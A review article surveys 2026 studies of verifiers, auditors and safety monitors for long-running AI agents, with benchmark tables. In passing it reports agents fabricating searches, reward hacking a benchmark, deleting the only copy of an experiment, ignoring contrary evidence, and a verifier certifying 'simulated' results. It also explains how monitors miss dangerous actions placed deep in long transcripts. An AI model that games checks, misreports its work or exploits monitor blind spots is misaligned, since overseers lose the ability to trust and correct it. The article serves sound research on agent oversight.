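VeriHarness runs one investigation to check the points where the attempts differ and another to look for errors in the points where they agree. The model then chooses the best attempt and corrects it using the evidence from both. The same model does the original work and the checking.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks of long office tasks, such as writing reports, building spreadsheets and editing code, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows average scores across the benchmarks.

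| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice, without correction | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness improved scores on every benchmark with both models. Voting, which worked well in MAKER, barely helped. On one benchmark, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

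The search for shared errors never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had got right. For about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, it had checked an intermediate result that was right, and the mistake was in a later step.

Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and also correcting the chosen attempt roughly tripled the cost. Generating the ten attempts for each task cost far more, at roughly $4 per attempt. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts. Their baselines used the same ten attempts, but a user who would otherwise make one attempt has to pay for all ten.

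*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on tests. One model call lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot lower the standard. Other calls devise tests, run them on the finished work and review the results. An ordinary program then turns the evidence into a verdict. A test that cannot run does not count in the agent's favour.

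Using the same underlying model, Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a successful attempt on 80 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 74. A different version of LLM-as-a-Verifier had scored about 78. Perfect selection would have reached 86. The scoring may overstate Agent-as-a-Verifier's performance, because a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct.

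Its errors included approving a failed attempt on two tasks. On two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it applied a requirement too literally.

In another case, the agent had to write a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. The program passed the benchmark's tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a weakness in the scoring. The error may have been unintentional, since the matrix contained numbers around 10²³ and the program failed because of rounding.

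### Checking claims while the agent works

Agent-as-a-Verifier can also check an agent's claims during a run. If a test disproves a claim, the harness sends the agent the counterexample. Sun and colleagues compared the same agent with and without this feedback:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
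| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one mathematics problem, the agent reached the same wrong answer in both conditions. This answer differed from the correct value by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier disproved it by analysis, and the agent then found the right answer.

These are some of the largest gains in this line of research, but each agent attempted each task only once. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. If the verifier had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the unassisted agent as much computing, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the checks.

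### Do the gains grow with task length?

Apart from MAKER, these studies give only indirect evidence about task length. The most relevant comes from Kang and colleagues, who measured how often their trained verifier chose the same action as GPT-5.6 Sol at different points in a run. The two agreed 68% of the time in the first four turns but only 54% between turns 17 and 32.

This suggests that a verifier may become less reliable later in a run, when the agent's own errors may also be more common. But agreement with a stronger model does not guarantee correctness, and the later turns come only from longer runs, which may have involved harder tasks.

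Zhang and colleagues report that choosing among ten attempts with VeriHarness raised the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer. Choosing can help only when results are mixed, as GPT-5's were on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

As tasks get longer, more of them may move first from certain success to mixed results, and then to certain failure. The benefit of choosing among finished attempts would then rise and then fall, as in the table at the start of this section.

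Choosing at each step could avoid that decline, but the gains on real tasks are far below the simple model's predictions, partly because many failures are not random mistakes. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 failed about 24.5% of tasks in a single attempt. Always choosing the best of three attempts would have reduced this to 17.8%, leaving more than two-thirds of the failures. Choosing better actions within a run might rescue some of those tasks, but only if the agent proposes such actions.

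### Correctness and harm

These verifiers check for correctness, not harm. For coding tasks, Kwok and colleagues' verifier checks whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form and whether the record contains signs of errors, but not whether the user authorised the agent's actions.

A correctness verifier can therefore make an agent more capable of harm. In CyberGym, the agent has to produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. Sun and colleagues' verifier raised the agent's success rate from 74% to 90%.

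Choosing among many attempts might also favour unauthorised shortcuts. If 5% of attempts took a forbidden shortcut that worked, a set of ten would contain at least one such attempt 40% of the time. A verifier that scored only the result would not penalise that attempt, and might select it if the permitted attempts had failed.

Running several full attempts is also risky because each one can affect the outside world. Five attempts to pay a bill in a live system could pay it five times, and choosing the best attempt afterwards would not return the money. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, which is easy to provide for a coding benchmark but difficult for work that involves other people or companies.

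Choosing among proposed actions avoids this problem, since only the chosen action takes effect. It is also a natural point to check for harm. The harness could remove any proposal that breaks a rule, then choose the most promising of the rest. If any proposals remained, the agent could continue without having to recover from a rejection.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into very small steps could also improve safety. Each model call would see and control only a small part of the task, which would make the system easier to audit and make it harder for agents to work together on something harmful. Their experiment could not test this, because no move in the puzzle could cause harm.

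## Independent audits in long tasks

A verifier can judge each action before it runs, or a whole attempt after it ends. Some recent harnesses instead divide a long task into pieces and use a separate model call to check the result of each piece before the agent builds on it.

### One round of work

The main example comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divided an agent's work among three roles. Each round has four steps:

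1. The manager reads the user's request and a record of what is finished and what remains. It has no access to the computer. It writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, criteria for accepting the result and limits on what the executor may do.
2. The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, meaning that it does not see the history of earlier rounds. It has up to 30 minutes and is the only role allowed to change anything. It writes a short report, and the harness discards the rest of its history.
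3. The auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the files, logs and screens without changing them. It sees the executor's report but has to find its own evidence for each claim.
4. The manager updates the record, marking a requirement as complete only if the audit supports it. It then sets another subtask, stops, or asks the user for information or permission.

A task can take up to 25 rounds.

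The aim was to finish more tasks, but a safety engineer would want many of the same features. No single role can plan, do and certify the work. The auditor has read-only tools, and if the harness detects a change to the task's files during an audit, the audit cannot count as proof of completion. The auditor also rates the integrity of each result as clean, suspect or a violation, based on factors such as where a file came from and whether the executor deleted something it should have kept. A result can therefore meet the acceptance criteria and still fail the audit.

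The design has gaps as a safety layer. The audit happens after the executor has acted, so it cannot stop an irreversible action. The auditor does not see the executor's full history, so it could miss an action that left no trace on the computer. In the main tests, the same model filled all three roles, so it could make the same mistake in each.

### Results with the same model

Ma and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus on three benchmarks. On the first two in the table, they compared Claude Code alone with a version of the harness that used Claude Code as its executor.

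| Benchmark | Success without the harness | Success with the harness | Tokens, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 (output only) |

WeaveBench has 114 tasks that require both graphical programs and the command line. The harness completed 92 of them, compared with 59 for Claude Code alone, a gap too large to be chance. But many of the tasks require screenshots as evidence, and a model judges the agent's record of its work. This scoring suits a harness that requires proof at every round, so the gain could be smaller where users care only about the finished work.

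Terminal-Bench is a stronger test in this respect because it uses hidden tests to determine whether the agent succeeded. The harness succeeded in 206 of 267 runs, compared with 186 for the baseline. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The harness also used fewer tokens, so a larger budget cannot explain the improvement.

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 office tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The baseline completed three tasks and the harness completed nine, but this comparison is weaker because the baseline could use only the graphical interface, while the harness could also use the command line.

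A test with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld tasks had the same flaw. Success rose from 7 tasks (20.6%) to 12 (35.3%). The harness completed eight tasks that the baseline had not, but did not complete three that the baseline had, scoring zero on two of them. A split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

### Which tasks improved?

The gains on WeaveBench ranged from 60 points for design tasks to 5.6 points for desktop tasks, where the baseline already succeeded 83% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, system administration improved most among the larger categories, from 16 successes in 27 runs to 24. Mathematics fell from 11 successes in 12 runs to 9, and data science from 19 in 24 to 16.

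Ma and colleagues conclude that the harness helps most when an agent must keep track of many things that depend on each other, such as installed programs, settings and running services. It helps less on short analytical tasks, where the difficulty is a single piece of reasoning that the model may be unable to do. If the auditor misunderstands the requirement, the harness may produce what they call "a confidently verified wrong answer".

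This explanation fits the idea that checks help more on longer tasks, but the benchmark sorts tasks by difficulty rather than length, and the gains did not rise or fall steadily with difficulty. Success rose by 12.2 points on hard tasks, 4.2 on medium ones and 16.7 on easy ones, although the last figure represents only two extra successes in 12 runs.

The harness also seems to help failing runs while slightly harming good ones. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Qwen's scores rose to between 0.30 and 0.92 on the six tasks where it had scored 0.04 or less, and fell on all four where it had scored above 0.9. Part of this pattern may be chance, since a second run of the same agent would also tend to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest. But that would not explain why the average rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

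### Why an audit can save tokens

The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the harness's tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the manager used no more than about 8%. The executor accounted for the largest differences in token use. On WeaveBench, the executor alone used about 1.8 times as many tokens as the baseline agent. On Terminal-Bench, it used about 0.4 times as many, so the whole harness used fewer tokens than the baseline even with the auditor and manager included.

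Fresh contexts may explain some of this saving because they give the executor less history to reread, though the executor may need several rounds to finish.

The number of rounds probably depends on the model. The game tasks offer a comparison:

| Model | Average score, without and with the harness | Tokens per task, without and with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68, 0.81 | 16.5 million, 11.1 million |
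| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.52, 0.73 | 10.7 million, 34.3 million |

On one Minesweeper task, Qwen's token use rose from 6 million to 97 million, while Opus's fell from 8.8 million to 4.9 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus, the stronger model, satisfied its contracts in fewer rounds, while Qwen had to repeat and repair more work. If the same holds on other tasks, the overhead of this kind of audit should shrink as models improve.

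### An audit that caught a mistake

One WeaveBench task involved Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs. The agent had to find a faulty link between two jobs and save screenshots of several views as evidence. One screenshot had the filename for the Gantt view, which shows jobs on a timeline, but the image showed the grid view.

A check of the filenames alone would have passed this work. The auditor noticed the mismatch, so the manager left the requirement open and assigned a new subtask to capture the correct view. The harness did not have to repeat the rest of the investigation.

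In another case, Claude Code was diagnosing a drop in video quality when a dialog box in Wireshark, a network analysis program, stopped responding. The agent recognised the problem but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps, and it scored 0.59. With the harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the missing evidence. Later executors went straight to that evidence, and the score was 0.92. The agent had already known that the dialog was broken, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the saved record and the fresh start rather than from the audit.

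### Separating the audit from memory and planning

Ma and colleagues introduced the record, the fresh contexts and the audits together, and no experiment in the paper or its appendices removes only the audits. The results therefore cannot show how much the audits contributed. Three other studies tested checks on their own.

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck using information from the web. A verifier compared the finished work with the original request, and the agent repaired any defects the verifier found. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) started with a simple agent and added one component at a time, including a separate verifier.

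*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that keeps an explicit record of the state of its environment and of what it still has to learn or do. A separate model call checks each update to the record for contradictions and for conflicts with the evidence. The table includes the paper's results with Qwen 3.7-Plus on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and RCA-100, which tests the diagnosis of software failures.

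| Study and benchmark | Score without the check | Score with the check | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, everyday tasks | 77.1 | 80.4 | 28 to 30 minutes |
| Pan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 73.0 | 73.2 | 1.1 to 2.3 agent calls |
| Pan and colleagues, OSWorld | 44.4 | 52.8 | 1.1 to 1.4 agent calls |
| Luo and colleagues, ALFWorld | 73.9 | 88.8 | Not reported |
| Luo and colleagues, RCA-100 | 31.1 | 38.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 million tokens |

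Every score rose, but some gains are less certain than they look. In the first study, the verifier raised the average score by 3.3 points but led to repairs on only 3.9% of tasks. Even if every repair had turned a zero into a perfect score, the average would have risen by only 3.9 points, so part of the gain is probably random variation between runs. Dividing the task into subtasks gave the same gain but took 10.6 extra minutes, and using both methods together raised the score by 5.0 points.

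In the second study, the verifier helped the agent solve one more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld percentages all fit a sample of 36 tasks, so the gain there would be three tasks. Saving the agent's state in files helped more than the verifier on both benchmarks, by 2.6 and 13.9 points. Much of the improvement from LongHorizon-Harness could likewise come from its record rather than its auditor.

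The third study gives the strongest support for checking. Luo and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks, and removing the check lowered success in all 12 combinations, by between 0.3 and 14.9 points. However, on RCA-100, the full system used about five times as many tokens as a simple agent that scored 24.3%.

### An outside test of the same harness

Luo and colleagues also compared LongHorizon-Harness with their own system. The next table shows how much LongHorizon-Harness raised or lowered success relative to a simple agent that kept its whole history. LOCA-Bench tests whether agents complete tasks in environments with long descriptions, and ClinDiag tests medical diagnosis.

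| Model | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | +9.7 | +9.0 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | +10.5 | −2.1 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The average gain is about 3 points, compared with 29 points on WeaveBench. Luo and colleagues had an interest in showing that their system was better, but their results suggest where an audit is useful. An auditor can confirm that a file exists or a service is running, but it cannot confirm an unfinished diagnosis in the same way, because the evidence so far may support several explanations.

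### When to audit

An audit can come too late to be useful. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) built a system that studies an agent's failed runs, proposes changes to its harness and keeps those that improve results. The self-checks it kept all act early. On one benchmark, for example, the harness compares each new memory with its source before saving it.

The system was also tested with auditors that re-examined every finished answer. On one benchmark of questions about long records, they fixed five wrong answers but spoiled nine correct ones. On the other, they fixed two and spoiled six. The models answering the questions were small, so stronger ones might do better. The auditors also reconsidered answers, whereas the verifier in Zheng and colleagues' study could compare files with a list of requirements.

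For software repairs, the system kept a rule that before the agent first edits an existing file, it must state a property the code has to preserve and write a script to test it. With this rule and three other changes, Claude Code passed 70.3% of the individual test checks on eight hard Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63.7%, at 3% more cost. But neither version passed every check on any task.

There is also some evidence that a checker works better with a fresh context. When Zhang and colleagues ran VeriHarness's two investigations in one context instead of separate ones, scores fell on every benchmark.

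### Short and long tasks in the same game

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) tests task length more directly. It describes an agent for open-world games in which one model controls the character and another gives it instructions. The paper compares two harnesses that use the same models. In the simpler one, the controller follows each instruction for a fixed time. The full harness checks the screen to see whether the instruction has worked, updates a memory, and recovers or changes the plan if necessary.

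| Tasks | Simpler harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, MineStudio | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Short tasks, OpenHA | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| Long tasks, LongBench | 10.7% | 25.0% |

A negative tax on long tasks would produce this pattern of almost no effect on short tasks and a large gain on long ones. However, the LongBench figures are consistent with 3 and 7 successes in 28 attempts, and if that was the sample, chance could easily explain the gap. The harness changed memory and planning as well as verification, so the experiment has the same limitation as the one by Ma and colleagues.

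### Harnesses that made little difference

More elaborate software around a model does not always help. METR (2026) tested whether the harnesses sold with coding agents would lengthen the time horizons it measures. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, METR's own harness, using GPT-5.

METR repeatedly resampled its data to compare the harnesses. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

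This result provides little evidence about independent audits, because neither commercial harness required one. Both were simple loops with detailed prompts and to-do lists, although Claude Code could call on subagents. Only Triframe had a built-in check, using several model calls to propose actions and others to rate them. METR notes that people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct them along the way, which the test did not allow.

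In one run, Opus made a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. An audit after the first or second step might have exposed the problem while there was still time to change the plan.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three coding harnesses on 36 long AI research tasks and found that the choice of harness changed the best score from three attempts by at most 0.035. Average scores varied more, by up to 0.055 for the model Kimi-K2.7-Code. A harness may therefore make a model more consistent without raising its best result. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that, in 12-hour runs, a mode that required validation before the agent could declare its goal complete often beat the standard harness, but the gains varied between tasks and models.

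Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects. Across 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, some harnesses reached the same accuracy as others at about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching to a specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. Their data cannot separate the effects of checks, tools and memory.

### Audits that become unnecessary

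An engineer at Anthropic tested a similar division of roles for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used the running application in a browser. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on success criteria, and one stage had 27.

The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced one that looked finished, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. With the harness, the game was playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer made only one comparison and judged the results personally, and the planner had also made the project more ambitious.

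The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment before it was useful. At first, it would find a real problem, decide it was minor and approve the work. The engineer still found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the harness to see which ones still mattered. The new model could work for more than two hours without dividing the project into stages, so the evaluator now checked the application only after the build. The evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on work that the model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button captured no sound.

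If this holds more widely, the task length at which audits become worthwhile depends on how capable the model is. A better model can reliably do longer tasks on its own, so audits become worthwhile only on longer or harder work.

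## What records of failed runs show

Records of failed runs can show where the errors began, how long they went unnoticed and what a check would have needed to detect, whereas experiments measure whether adding a check changed an agent's results.

### Tracing failures to their origin

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", analysed 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of those runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions for AI assistants.

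For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. The annotator then recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it, whether any agent or tool detected it, and which controls could have caught it.

A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and annotated it. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations made with the same method, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in the Who&When runs. The origin Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin can still agree with the human label, because a plan can contain a false assumption several steps before an agent acts on it.

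In their worked example, the error began when the agent decided to rename an account instead of searching the directory. It then messaged the wrong colleague, believing it had asked Alex. Two observations showed evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not react. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A layer that checked only such actions would have checked just those two, even in this long run.

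In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later, so if the only audit had come at the end, agents would typically have built on an error for most of their work. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that never took place.

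### Evidence that agents ignored

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

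An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop.

The data include no successful repairs largely because of how Wang and colleagues selected the runs. If an agent removed the error, the run might have succeeded and so been left out of a collection of failures. The annotator also looked specifically for an error that survived to the end.

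Longer runs contained contradicting evidence more often. Magentic-One, in which one agent directs four others, had a median run of 33 steps, and 90% of its failures contained such evidence. For CaptainAgent, with a median of nine steps, the figure was 64%. A check may therefore have more evidence to use on a long task, although the two systems also differ in design.

### Which controls could have reached the errors

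Claude listed every type of control that would have detected the error and been able to act on the affected part of the system, and named the most direct one. The table gives the main results.

| Control | Failures it could have reached | Failures where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
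| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

Checkpoints probably score so low because a checkpoint does not detect anything by itself. Claude separately judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had reached state that the agent shared with others.

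The checkpoint formula assumes that a retry has a fresh chance of success, and most of these failures would break that assumption. But the figure of 56 may be too high, because a model can choose differently when it returns to a decision.

Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place, so the counts in the table are judgments about what evidence a control could have had. A judge given that evidence might have failed to act on it, as the agents did. The runs also cannot be used to measure false alarms, because all of them failed. A judge that rejected everything would have caught all 95 failures, but it would also stop every successful run.

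*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that failed runs can be misleading when examined alone. Mohammadi inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of error, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. These errors had not changed the reply, so the model was given the same text as in the correct runs, and its apparent detection rate was its false-alarm rate. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these errors and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

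The Who&When records contain one probable example of a safety layer stopping harmless work. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 runs and found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter crashed none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs, most of which were much shorter.

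The filter was probably raising false alarms, since the tasks were ordinary benchmark questions. It may not have caused many of the failures, because Claude annotated 95 of them and traced only one to an error at the very end of a run. But the filter left the agents no chance to recover.

### How long errors stay hidden

Records that include successful runs allow a fairer comparison. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The agents used seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled every label.

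In the median failed run, which lasted 27 steps, the decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12 the run had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16, around ten steps after the error. There was often less time for a repair than these medians suggest. Half the runs had one step or less between the decisive error and the point of no recovery, though 44% had at least three.

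One agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent took the lack of output as success. It built an entire website in the wrong folder before Git reported at step 23 that there was no repository there. Checking the current folder right after step 2 would have exposed the mistake.

Many of the errors look repairable in this way. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted before checking. In 33% it lacked the necessary knowledge or ability, and the environment caused most of the rest.

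In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhao and colleagues counted responses in failed runs only up to the point of no recovery, which often came before the first signal.

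*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also covers both outcomes, with human labels for 2,518 runs. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. In some successful runs, agents did serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but it passed because the benchmark checked only the assigned task.

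Catching errors as they happen is much harder than finding them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. When given only the task's name, the model detected 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point, and adding the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%. Its false-alarm rate on the early parts of successful runs was 2% to 3%, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they reached the point of no recovery.

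Whether such a monitor helps depends on how often the agent fails. The agents in this study succeeded 34% of the time. In 100 of their runs, the monitor would give a timely warning in about six failures and raise a false alarm in about one success. With an agent that succeeded 95% of the time, the same rates would produce less than one timely warning and about three false alarms per 100 runs. Checking each run repeatedly could add more false alarms.

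A monitor also does better when it is told exactly what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models on leaks in which an assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type for a delivery address. Telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Safety rules forgotten over long histories

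An agent can also lose track of a safety rule and break it because the user stated it much earlier in the conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure and calls it GHOST.

The SCARBench benchmark has 103 tasks involving files, email, payments and similar work. In one task, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The user and agent then discuss unrelated subjects, such as Japanese literature and Bauhaus architecture, for 84 messages before the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. Each task has four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule in the final request.

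Without a reminder, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs with a short history and 12.4% of runs with a long one. Adding a reminder after the long history brought the rate back to 1.0%, so the model could follow the rule but was more likely to fail to apply it when it appeared only much earlier in the history. For all seven models, requiring the agent to recall the rule reduced safe success more after long histories than after short ones.

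This is unusually direct evidence about length because only the history changed, not the task. But the task was always short, and the long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than many coding sessions.

As with other slips, even a small chance of breaking a rule makes a violation likely once an agent has had enough opportunities.

Shen and colleagues designed a guard with two layers. A language model reads each user message, saves any lasting safety rule, and adds the rule to later requests where it applies. A program checks each proposed action against the active rules before the action runs. If the action would break a rule, the program either carries out the missing step, such as making a backup, or blocks the action.

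The next table gives results for long histories without a reminder. "All successes" counts both the runs that completed the task safely and those that broke the rule.

| Model | Safe successes, without and with the guard | All successes, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3%, 94.0% | 88.7%, 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6%, 88.5% | 89.3%, 88.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6%, 84.9% | 82.5%, 84.9% |
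| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.9%, 85.4% | 78.6%, 85.4% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 76.7%, 86.6% | 86.2%, 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.0%, 81.2% | 78.1%, 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5%, 10.7% | 28.5%, 17.9% |

Safe success rose for all seven models. Overall success, which also counts tasks completed while breaking rules, rose for five of them, so the safety tax was negative for those five even by that measure. Overall success fell by 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 10.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model that already failed most tasks.

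The guard's ability to perform missing steps may explain part of the gain. GPT-5.5's safe success rate was 94.0% with the guard and 88.7% when the user only repeated the rule. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 47.0% to 76.3% with the rules restored, to 77.1% with the program alone, and to 81.2% with both.

The benchmark favours the guard in two ways. Its rules require one action before another, so every task can be finished safely, whereas an outright ban could make a task impossible. Every task also has a rule that applies, so the results do not show how often the guard would impose an old rule on a task the rule was not meant to cover.

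### Monitors on short and long transcripts

Long histories also make monitors less accurate. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the start of records in which coding agents performed a subtly dangerous action. As monitors, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original records. Martin and Roger had adjusted the monitors' instructions to keep false alarms on harmless records below 2%.

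Dangerous actions were hardest to find in the middle of a record. When 500,000 harmless tokens came before the action and 100,000 came after it, a monitor that did not reason before answering caught only 5% of dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better, but its accuracy also fell.

Length can increase suspicion of harmless runs too. *Paranoid Monitors* tested monitors on lengthened records of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones. Changing the alarm threshold would not solve that problem, because a monitor that scores harmless runs higher will tend to stop the wrong ones.

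Ordinary mistakes are also harder to locate in longer runs. *DeFA* (2026) introduces a method for locating the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, the method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude's annotations fell within one step of the human label in 66% of the shorter CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

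Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a longer run has more steps to choose from. It also contains more mistakes that did not decide the outcome. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, with only one critical error in each. Longer runs contained more errors. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between length and accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs, though very long Magentic-One runs were particularly difficult.

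A harness can limit the loss by running the monitor at several points, so that a dangerous action is still recent when the monitor reads it. Martin and Roger found that more frequent monitoring improved detection. Reminders after each tool call also helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones in the middle of long records. In their method, each check rereads the session from the beginning, so if the harness checks every step, a session ten times as long requires about a hundred times as much reading.

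## Approval, sandboxing and monitoring in deployed agents

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked its user by default to approve every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Sandboxes, classifiers and monitors can do much of this checking instead, but they behave very differently from human approval as runs get longer.

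### What a prompt costs

Suppose an agent needs approval after every two minutes of work, and its user takes ten seconds to answer. A two-minute task then takes two minutes and ten seconds, and a six-hour task, with 180 prompts, takes six and a half hours. The delay is about 8% in both cases. But on the six-hour task the user has to stay at the screen the whole time, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

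If the user checks only once every half hour, the agent works for two minutes and then waits 28 minutes for an answer. The table shows how this affects the six-hour task, and what would change if the harness removed nine out of ten prompts.

| The user | 30 prompts per hour of work | 3 prompts per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in ten seconds | Done in 6.5 hours | Done in just over 6 hours |
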